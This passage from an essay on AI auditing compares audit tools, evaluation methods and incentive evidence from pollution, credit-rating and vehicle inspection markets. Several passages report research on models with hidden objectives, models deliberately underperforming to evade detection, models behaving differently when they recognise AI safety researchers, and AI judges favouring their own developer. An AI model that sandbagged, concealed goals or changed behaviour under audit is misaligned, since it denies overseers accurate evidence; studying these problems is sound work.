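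Auditors can also cheat inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees, and KPMG staff revised some of the working papers before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspectorates also face political opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

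Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit. This would be easier for an AI inspector than for the PCAOB, because retesting software is much easier than recounting last year's stock. The developer would have to keep the exact version that the first auditor tested.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

An inspector who reopens an audit file can see that the auditor skipped a test, but not how many faults the auditor would have caught. To measure that, the inspector has to know where the faults are, and the surest way to know is to plant them before the audit.

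The inspector could take a copy of the CV-ranking software, add 20 faults and send it to an auditor as an ordinary job. One fault might take points off any CV that mentions a women's sports team. A subtler fault might do this only if the applicant has also spent more than a year out of work. The inspector could also plant faults in the paperwork, such as an approval signed a week after the release it was supposed to authorise. Some auditors should get a copy with no added faults, because otherwise an auditor that reports faults everywhere would score perfectly.

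If the auditor finds 14 of the 20 planted faults, the measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If the auditor found 70 out of 100 over several jobs, the range would narrow to between 60% and 78%. An inspector would therefore need many planted faults before ranking one firm above another.

Software engineers have used a similar method since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program. If an auditor finds 70% of the planted faults and seven real ones, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the software probably had about ten real faults (7 ÷ 0.7), of which about three remain. Real faults are often harder to find, though, because people tend to plant the kinds they already know how to look for.

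In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The result fits the claim by Brundage and colleagues that level 1 access cannot rule out concealment, though four teams are too few to settle the question.

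In another exercise that year, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team altered several models, some of which then deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably identify these models, even with access to the inner workings of all of them. Level 2 auditors are supposed to look for this behaviour, so a level 2 label may imply more assurance than current methods can provide.

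These exercises tested research methods, and the participants knew that something might be wrong. No regulator or accreditor is known to have sent a doctored system to a commercial AI auditor without warning. Airports show why the surprise matters. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners had all had official training. A covert test of an AI auditor would need a company willing to pose as the client and rules to keep the doctored copy away from real applicants. Neither seems very hard to arrange. Proficiency tests, in which several laboratories openly test the same item, are easier to organise but give auditors a reason to try harder than usual.

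### Stale methods, small firms and incumbents

Standards may preserve methods that experts will soon abandon. Brundage and colleagues accept that standards change over years while AI changes within months, and they want fixed goals with methods that auditors can revise. Raji and colleagues report that errors fell when Belgium adopted more rule-based standards for financial audits, but they also cite research suggesting that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment. Planted faults would avoid part of this difficulty, because an auditor can find them by any method. They are less useful where people disagree about what counts as a fault, as with some measures of fairness.

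Cost is a more serious objection for ordinary AI products. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for the security of computer products, which took six months to a year on average and was too expensive for many firms. Few sellers of CV-ranking software could afford even a level 1 audit at the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors also face fixed costs, which small specialists must spread over fewer clients. After the PCAOB's creation, more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that those firms had been worse, on average, than the ones that stayed, so some of the departures probably improved audit quality. There is no comparable evidence about AI auditors, and costs could just as easily drive out good small firms as bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting unaccredited specialists do technical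 work under an accredited lead auditor, which would keep some of them in business.

The rules may also favour the firms that help write them. BSI is Britain's national standards body, the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and a member of the new consortium. Its press release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers, many of them presumably its competitors. UKAS, which charges for accreditation, is also a member. Both have expertise the consortium needs, and the warning may well be right, but both would gain from compulsory accreditation.

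Congress dealt with this problem when it set up the PCAOB. Only two of the board's five members may be certified public accountants, and most of its funding comes from levies on listed companies and brokers. The British consortium has no such limits and perhaps does not need them while its code is voluntary.

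## Do different audit tools agree about the same AI system?

Accreditation and inspection can establish that an auditor is competent, but two competent auditors may still reach different findings about the same AI system if they use different tools. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten language models. Most of the tests found bias, but they disagreed on which models were the most biased. All ten tests are research instruments, so the study is only indirect evidence about commercial audit tools.

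### Ten bias tests on ten models

All the tests measured gender bias about jobs. They had 12 to 40 items each, 268 in total, covering 40 occupations. The researchers sent every item three times to models from American, Chinese and European developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. They then put the results of eight tests on a common scale, where a positive score means a model favours men or follows the stereotype and a negative score means it favours women.

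| Test | What the model has to do | Average size of bias | Net direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Write a description of a person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with pairs of mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
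| OpinionQA | Answer an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Write a letter of reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | Below 0 |
| BOLD | Continue a text freely | 0.06 | −0.04 | Below 0 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make yes-or-no decisions with the names swapped | 0.04 | 0.00 | Below 0 |

The size column averages the models' scores, ignoring their direction. Reliability is how closely a test's results match when it is repeated with a fresh sample of items. To estimate it, the researchers split each test's items in half, scored the models on each half, and correlated the two sets of scores, adjusting for the length of the full test. A value near 1 means that new items would put the models in much the same order, while a value at or below 0 means that the order provides no usable information.

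The two tests missing from the table, BBQ and BiasAsker, were too easy for the models, or "saturated". BBQ asks questions without the information needed to answer them, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype, and BiasAsker asks the model to compare groups. The models nearly always gave the neutral answer, "unknown" on BBQ and "equal" on BiasAsker. Only Gemini 3 Flash stood out, answering "equal" on BiasAsker 45% of the time, compared with 98% for the typical model. A model can still get an impressive certificate from a saturated test. GPT-5.2 had a bias score of zero on BBQ, yet it strongly favoured women when it had to choose between equal candidates.

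Guey and colleagues count all eight tests in the table as detecting bias because the average size of the scores is above zero by more than the margin of error. This standard is easy to meet, since an average that ignores direction is above zero even if the scores are pure noise, much as ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads.

A better sign is whether a test still shows bias in the same direction when the researchers redraw its items at random. The first five tests in the table did so in at least 95% of redraws. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval did so only about half the time, as expected by chance, and BOLD found a bias too small to matter. It seems safer to say that five of the ten tests clearly found gender bias.

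### How much the rankings agreed

Kendall's W measures how far several tools put the same systems in the same order, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose three tools rank four models from least biased (1) to most biased (4):

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tool 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tool 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of ranks | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

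The sums are close to their average of 7.5 because a high rank from one tool offsets a low rank from another. Their differences from 7.5 are −0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the squares of these differences add up to S = 5. With m tools and n models, W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), which gives 60/540, or 0.11. If the tools agreed completely, the sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, giving S = 45 and W = 1.

A value of W means little without knowing what chance would produce. Random rankings seldom cancel out exactly, so their W is above 0 on average. The average is 1 divided by the number of tools, which is 0.33 for three tools and about 0.12 for eight. The three tools above agree less than random rankings usually do, mainly because the third tool's ranking reverses the first's.

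Guey and colleagues compared the eight tests in the table on nine models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 because it refused to take the hiring test. Agreement among the tests' rankings, measured by W, was 0.07. They shuffled each test's ranking at random 20,000 times, and about 83% of the shuffles produced at least as much agreement (p = 0.83).

The models' rankings in the published scores varied from test to test. Mistral Large was the most biased model on four tests, but on the hiring test it was the least biased and favoured neither sex. The sum of each model's eight ranks fell between 31 and 47, whereas complete agreement would have produced sums from 8 to 72.

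With only nine models, the study could easily have missed weak agreement. But any W above 0.23 would have been distinguishable from chance, so the study would almost certainly have detected agreement as strong as that among ESG raters, whose average correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a W of roughly 0.6 for eight tools. The comparison is a little unfair to the bias tests, because the ESG raters scored 924 very different companies, while the leading language models closely resemble each other.

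The result also held across five ways of scoring and selecting the tests. W stayed between 0.05 and 0.21, never significantly above chance. Without BiasLab, the study's own instrument, W was 0.08.

They also repeated the analysis for social class and age. W was 0.10 for class and 0.32 for age. The age result was significant (p = 0.012), but it was based on seven models and was no longer significant when they excluded saturated tests, as they had done for gender.

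### Noise or different questions

The tests may disagree because they measure the same thing badly or because they measure different things. These explanations call for different remedies, since better tests would agree in the first case but disagree more clearly in the second.

Noise certainly explains part of the disagreement. No test had a reliability above 0.57, and even the higher estimates are uncertain: the plausible range for the hiring test runs from −0.54 to 0.97. In every test, differences between models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest came from differences between items. Scores this noisy would be unlikely to agree closely even if all the tests measured the same bias.

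Adding items would make the tests more reliable. Under a standard formula, raising a test's reliability from r to 0.8 takes 4(1 − r)/r times as many items. The hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. Writing a thousand good questions takes work, but a company that sells an audit tool can spread the cost over many clients. A buyer could reasonably ask how many items a tool has and whether the seller has measured its reliability.

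To check whether noise alone explained the disagreement, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Real differences in bias should be larger in this group, making the models easier to rank even with a noisy test. Some tests became more reliable, but agreement did not improve. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. Only two of the six tests used in this comparison rated the weaker group as more biased than the leading one. Guey and colleagues conclude from these results that the tests probably measure different things.

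The control experiment is weaker evidence for that than it first appears. Marked Personas improved from 0.39 to 0.71, but BiasLab rose only from 0.11 to 0.22 and OpinionQA from 0.04 to 0.13, while two other tests stayed below zero. The experiment left out the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and the hiring test. Tests whose results are still mostly noise would probably disagree with each other whatever they measured.

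The direction of the bias is better evidence. The models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate or take a position on a statement, but followed gender stereotypes when they wrote descriptions or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Random error would not produce such a consistent split. The split was even sharper on social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions but still leaned mildly towards class stereotypes in their written descriptions. Age did not fit the pattern, since the models favoured younger candidates in the hiring test but leaned the other way in BiasLab.

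So two auditors could test the same model for gender bias, report opposite results and both be right. Which result a buyer needs depends on how the model will be used. An employer whose software ranks CVs should care most about tests that force the model to choose, while a company that uses a model to draft job advertisements should care more about tests of free writing. An auditor who picks a test because it is well known, without asking what the system will do, may even get the direction of the bias wrong.

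Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every item in the hiring test on the grounds that it could not decide from names alone, arguably the best answer. Scoring a refusal as zero bias would reward any model that refuses, while leaving the model out would remove it from the comparison for behaving well. The researchers recommend reporting the refusal rate next to the bias score. The refusal rate can also vary by subject. Claude refused most of the hiring items about age but only 8% of those about class.

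The study's most important limitation is that the researchers rebuilt all ten tests from published descriptions instead of running the original software, so some of the disagreement may come from the rebuilding. They also designed the hiring test themselves, which is one of the two most reliable tests and one of the two that favoured women. All the test items were in English, and none concerned race.

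### Three laboratories, one model

Even laboratories that use the same test can get different results. In late 2024 the government AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores on a set of school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text:

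| Institute | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths test, the results at first differed by more than five percentage points, although each problem has one correct answer and all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The institutes found the cause only after sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. They had set different length limits for answers, and their programs extracted the final number in different ways. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the program cuts it off before the last line or looks for the number in the wrong place.

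The reading test scores differed for another reason, which was how the teams prompted the model. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team told it to reason step by step and spent time refining the prompt. The institutes varied their prompts deliberately to measure the effect, so the difference was not a mistake. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the American score is closer to the best the model can do. If an auditor reports either score without the prompt, readers won't know how to interpret it.

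The wording of a prompt can affect test results more than the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, and reported that the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. Two auditors who each wrote their own questions could easily disagree about which model was more honest.

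The institutes' network ran two more joint exercises in 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results of the last one that July. Part of that exercise tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the participants changed one setting at a time. Making answers more random lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference.

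Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. The agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. All of these tasks could still be solved another way, but bugs that hinder the agent in a test of hacking ability make the model look safer than it is.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turned some of these lessons into guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always grading answers by the same criteria when comparing models. Whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on what evaluators want to learn. They should keep the prompt constant to see how models respond to it, but may need to adapt it to each model to find out what each is capable of. If they adapt it, they should record every change and its effect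 on the score. The advice is sensible, but two auditors could follow it and still report different numbers. It also does not cover agent testing in detail, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as a priority for the network's next guidance.

### Who marks the answers

A program can mark the answer to a maths problem, but deciding whether an answer is safe takes judgement. Auditors often leave that judgement to a second AI model, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Two auditors who use the same questions may then disagree because they use different judges.

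The second joint exercise tested two models in ten languages with questions about crime, privacy and other risky subjects. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the human judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning but then provided the harmful information. For example, one user claimed to have a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user.

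Judging an agent is harder still, because the judge has to follow a whole series of actions. In the third exercise, agents faced tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Both failed to recognise that moving money out of stolen accounts was malicious. They were more lenient than the human judges in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so an auditor cannot correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount.

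An AI judge may also judge models from its own developer too leniently. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) cut off the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models noticed that something was missing. A model was careless if it answered confidently instead of pointing out the gap or asking a question. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated itself careless in 14% of cases, the second-lowest rate of the four. The other three judges, from different developers, put its rate at 30%, the second-highest.

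Roughly a third of that 16-point gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 credited its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than expected, but this effect was not statistically significant by itself. When the results for all four judges were pooled, the preference for their own developer's model was significant (p = 0.04).

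Doctors were generally stricter than the AI judges. Of 50 answers, one clinician approved 52% and another 70%, while the AI judges approved 66–84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four AI judges had approved. The study is small and has a single author, who also found that 14 of the 33 different messages behind those 50 answers could still be answered after the cut. Still, it suggests the simple precaution of never letting a model be the only judge of its own answers.

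Human judges are not a fixed standard, though. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the risk of harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed most about answers concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do the most damage, and least about those concerning attention deficit disorder.

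Some of the disagreement arose because two psychiatrists applied different standards to one of the eight qualities, whether the answer made the limits of AI clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because the answers did not state outright that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the other rated 4.

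Jafari and colleagues argue that better instructions cannot resolve such differences because the psychiatrists have different views of what AI should do, but this is only partly convincing. If the instructions had said that an answer needs an explicit statement to score above 2, the three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the scores, though they would still have disagreed about whether to require the statement. Clear instructions can make scores consistent, but somebody has to decide what the instructions say. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores hides that decision, because a 2 and a 4 become a 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given.

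### When the model recognises the user

Two auditors could use the same questions, settings and judge and still get different answers because of who they are. In August the non-profit laboratory Transluce published an experiment on this. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes how they gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks on behalf of 280 users. A quarter of the users were well-known people in AI, another quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models learned who the user was from an email address and a short note, as they might in normal use.

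The average effect was small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was much larger for some people. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they seemed to come from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry. In a further test of Askell's name on 24 models from several developers, 22 became less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

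Zhong and colleagues varied who the user appeared to be but did not test how a model treats a known auditor. However, most of the largest effects involved AI safety researchers, the kind of people audit firms hire. If one firm's auditors use accounts in their own names and another's use anonymous ones, the two firms may be testing slightly different behaviour. Anonymous accounts would remove the most obvious clue to an auditor's identity, although models can identify some authors from their writing style.

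Recent models also seldom mention in their reasoning that they have recognised someone, which makes the problem harder for an auditor to notice. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3% of the cases that the researchers examined, compared with 64% for GLM-4.6, an older model. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not help anticipate new problems. Both seem right, since a sample of past conversations shows how a model really behaves but contains few of the rare situations that auditors build tests for.

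### Grades for companies, scores for models

Public assessments of AI can also differ because they cover different subjects, which is the scope divergence already familiar from ESG ratings.

The AI Safety Index, from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades companies. A panel of experts assesses such things as how each company evaluates risks, how it governs itself and how much it tells the public. The December 2025 edition gave Google DeepMind a C overall. UK AISI instead runs its own tests of how models behave. For example, it measures cheating, which it defines as going beyond the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid.

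A company's grade reflects practices such as whether it protects employees who report problems, while a cheating rate measures how often a particular model cheats. A buyer choosing an agent needs the cheating rate, and an investor may prefer the grade. A company could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results could still be right.

Two measures of cheating could also differ. The institute uses an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. A stricter monitor or a longer list of forbidden actions would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. Comparing cheating rates from different organisations is therefore risky unless they used the same tasks, rules and monitor.

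### What a proficiency test could settle

Medical laboratories had a similar problem in the 1940s. William Belk and F. William Sunderman sent identical samples to hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania and found that unsatisfactory results outnumbered satisfactory ones. Exercises like this became known as proficiency tests, and American law now requires laboratories to take them for many of the tests they run on patients.

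The organiser usually gives each laboratory a z-score, which is the difference between its result and the accepted value, divided by a standard deviation that the organiser considers reasonable for competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. To illustrate, if the accepted value for the 2024 maths results were 96% and the standard deviation one point, Singapore's original 89.9% would give a z-score of −6.1. The team would then have known that something was wrong before seeing anyone else's code. Singapore's corrected result would give 0.2, the American result 0.4 and the British result −1.2.

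For AI audits, the organiser would give every auditor access to the same frozen version of a model and state exactly what to measure. This should expose programs that misread answers, limits that cut answers short, broken test environments and tests with too few items to give a stable result. The organiser could also check each auditor's AI judge by sending out a few hundred answers that experts had already marked. Vendors could enter commercial tools without revealing how they work, because the organiser needs only the results. Those results would give buyers direct evidence about the products on sale, which Guey and colleagues' study of research instruments cannot provide.

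Prompts are a borderline case. If the organiser specified the prompt for the reading test, the three institutes would probably get similar scores. If each institute chose its own prompt, the scores would still range from 73.3 to 82.7, partly reflecting how hard each team had worked to get good answers from the model. Both exercises are useful, but only the one with a fixed prompt shows whether a laboratory can follow a procedure accurately.

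A proficiency test also needs an accepted value, and some questions have none. No organiser could have told the three psychiatrists which of them was right about what an AI must say about itself. There is also no accepted value to settle the difference between results from forced choices and results from free writing. One auditor might report that a model favours women when it chooses between candidates, and another that it follows the old stereotype when it describes people at work. A proficiency test could confirm that both had measured correctly, but the employer would still have to decide which finding matters for the job it wants the model to do.

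## Do client payment and competition bend the findings?

A proficiency test shows how well an auditor can measure while an organiser is watching, but not what the auditor will report about a client that pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Interviews have established that clients sometimes restrict AI audits or block publication, but no published study seems to compare AI auditors paid by different sources. The best evidence comes from older audit markets, especially a study of Indian factories in which researchers could remeasure the pollution.

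### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures a fixed list of pollutants and reports to the factory and the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

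Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. This happened even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

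The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
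- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

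Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors preferred numbers slightly below the limit, which let a factory pass without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
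|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still made up favorable numbers.

The new rules worked at least partly by changing how the same firms reported, rather than just by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often for factories under the new rules. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest. This is a reason for caution about the British plan to improve AI audits by starting with auditors' skills.

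Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules about six months after the last audits, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties on factories slightly over the limit, even when auditors reported honestly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

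The pollution result is less secure than the result on honesty. A few very high readings at factories under the old rules account for much of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

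### Which of the four changes worked

Nobody can tell from the experiment what random assignment or back-checks would have done alone, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. The researchers thought that 473 factories were too few to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, the business gained from a reputation for leniency may offset the deterrent effect of back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees would still lose money by doing the work properly.

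When accuracy pay began, auditors under the new rules reported more pollution, by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and had just shown them how accurate their first-year readings were against the back-checks, so some of the jump may have come from auditors realising that the checks were real. In surprise measurements under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately afterwards, which suggests that the fear of a check has an effect of its own.

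A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the package could not count on an 80% fall in false reports. It could learn more than researchers did from the Gujarat experiment if it introduced the parts one at a time, in randomly chosen groups of companies.

Back-checks would probably suit AI audits that run the system, because software is easy to retest. The right share to check depends on how many clients an auditor has. If an auditor falsifies results for ten clients and the inspector checks each with a probability of 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be checked. With three clients, the chance falls to 49%. Specialist AI auditors with a few large clients would therefore need either more frequent checks than pollution auditors or much heavier penalties.

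### When credit raters began charging borrowers

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easier for investors to share ratings without paying, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, and the gap created a natural experiment.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change, because Moody's had rated the same bonds.

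S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This makes it harder to believe that S&P had merely been too strict before.

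Higher ratings can still be good ones, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies switched to being paid by borrowers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later. The suggested reason is that borrowers share private information with the agencies they hire.

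The two studies can both be right, since a rater may learn more from a paying client and still resolve doubts in its favor. Without an independent measurement of each bond's risk, researchers can't easily separate the two effects. The Gujarat evidence is stronger because the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with back-checks.

Private information matters for AI audits too. If a reform ended the contract between developer and auditor, the auditor could become more independent but less well informed, unless a law also guaranteed access.

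### What competition did to credit ratings

Regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings, and the growth of a third agency, Fitch, let researchers test this. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how competition from Fitch affected the ratings Moody's and S&P issued between 1995 and 2006.

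The older agencies' credit ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. With stricter controls for differences between companies, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was less certain.

Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. One analysis found that in industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. They were only 2.2 times as likely in industries where Fitch had a large share.

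Shopping for a lenient rater is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid, so a borrower couldn't hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. A strict agency loses some business today in return for future profits, and those profits shrink when rivals take a share. AI developers can usually keep an unfavourable audit private, so competition among AI auditors could both help developers shop for a lenient auditor and weaken auditors' reason to protect their reputations.

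Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also used Fitch's market share but adjusted differently for unobserved features of each industry, and they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their rebuttal doesn't settle the matter, because Becker and Milbourn had tested several alternative explanations, but the case against competition can't depend on credit ratings alone.

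Becker and Milbourn cite research in which more competition among stock analysts improved their forecasts. They point out that investors, not the companies they analyze, indirectly pay these analysts, and that wrong forecasts soon become apparent. AI security audits sometimes get similarly quick feedback, but the audited company usually pays for them.

### Vehicle inspectors in New York

The clearest evidence that competition can make inspectors lenient comes from car emissions tests. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests, and drivers pay a price set by the state. Garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing their cars, since a driver whose car fails can go to another garage.

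*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites from 2007 to 2010. It found that, after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this increase means that roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. Pass rates kept rising up to about the fifth or sixth rival.

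The researchers didn't watch anyone cheat. They inferred it from where the effect appeared and where it did not:

- It was absent at sites that tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university. These sites had no customers to lose.
- It was about four times as strong at garages that had opened within the past year as at established ones.
- It was strong for cars built up to 2000 and close to zero for newer ones. A mechanic could erase a car's stored faults before the test, and the rules made this trick easier with older cars.

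Local differences in the cars are unlikely to explain all three patterns. The age limit is especially convincing evidence, because the same garages, facing the same rivals, seem to have become lenient only where the test was easy to manipulate. AI audits that depend on a client's own documents leave much more room for leniency than audits in which software runs a fixed set of secret test items.

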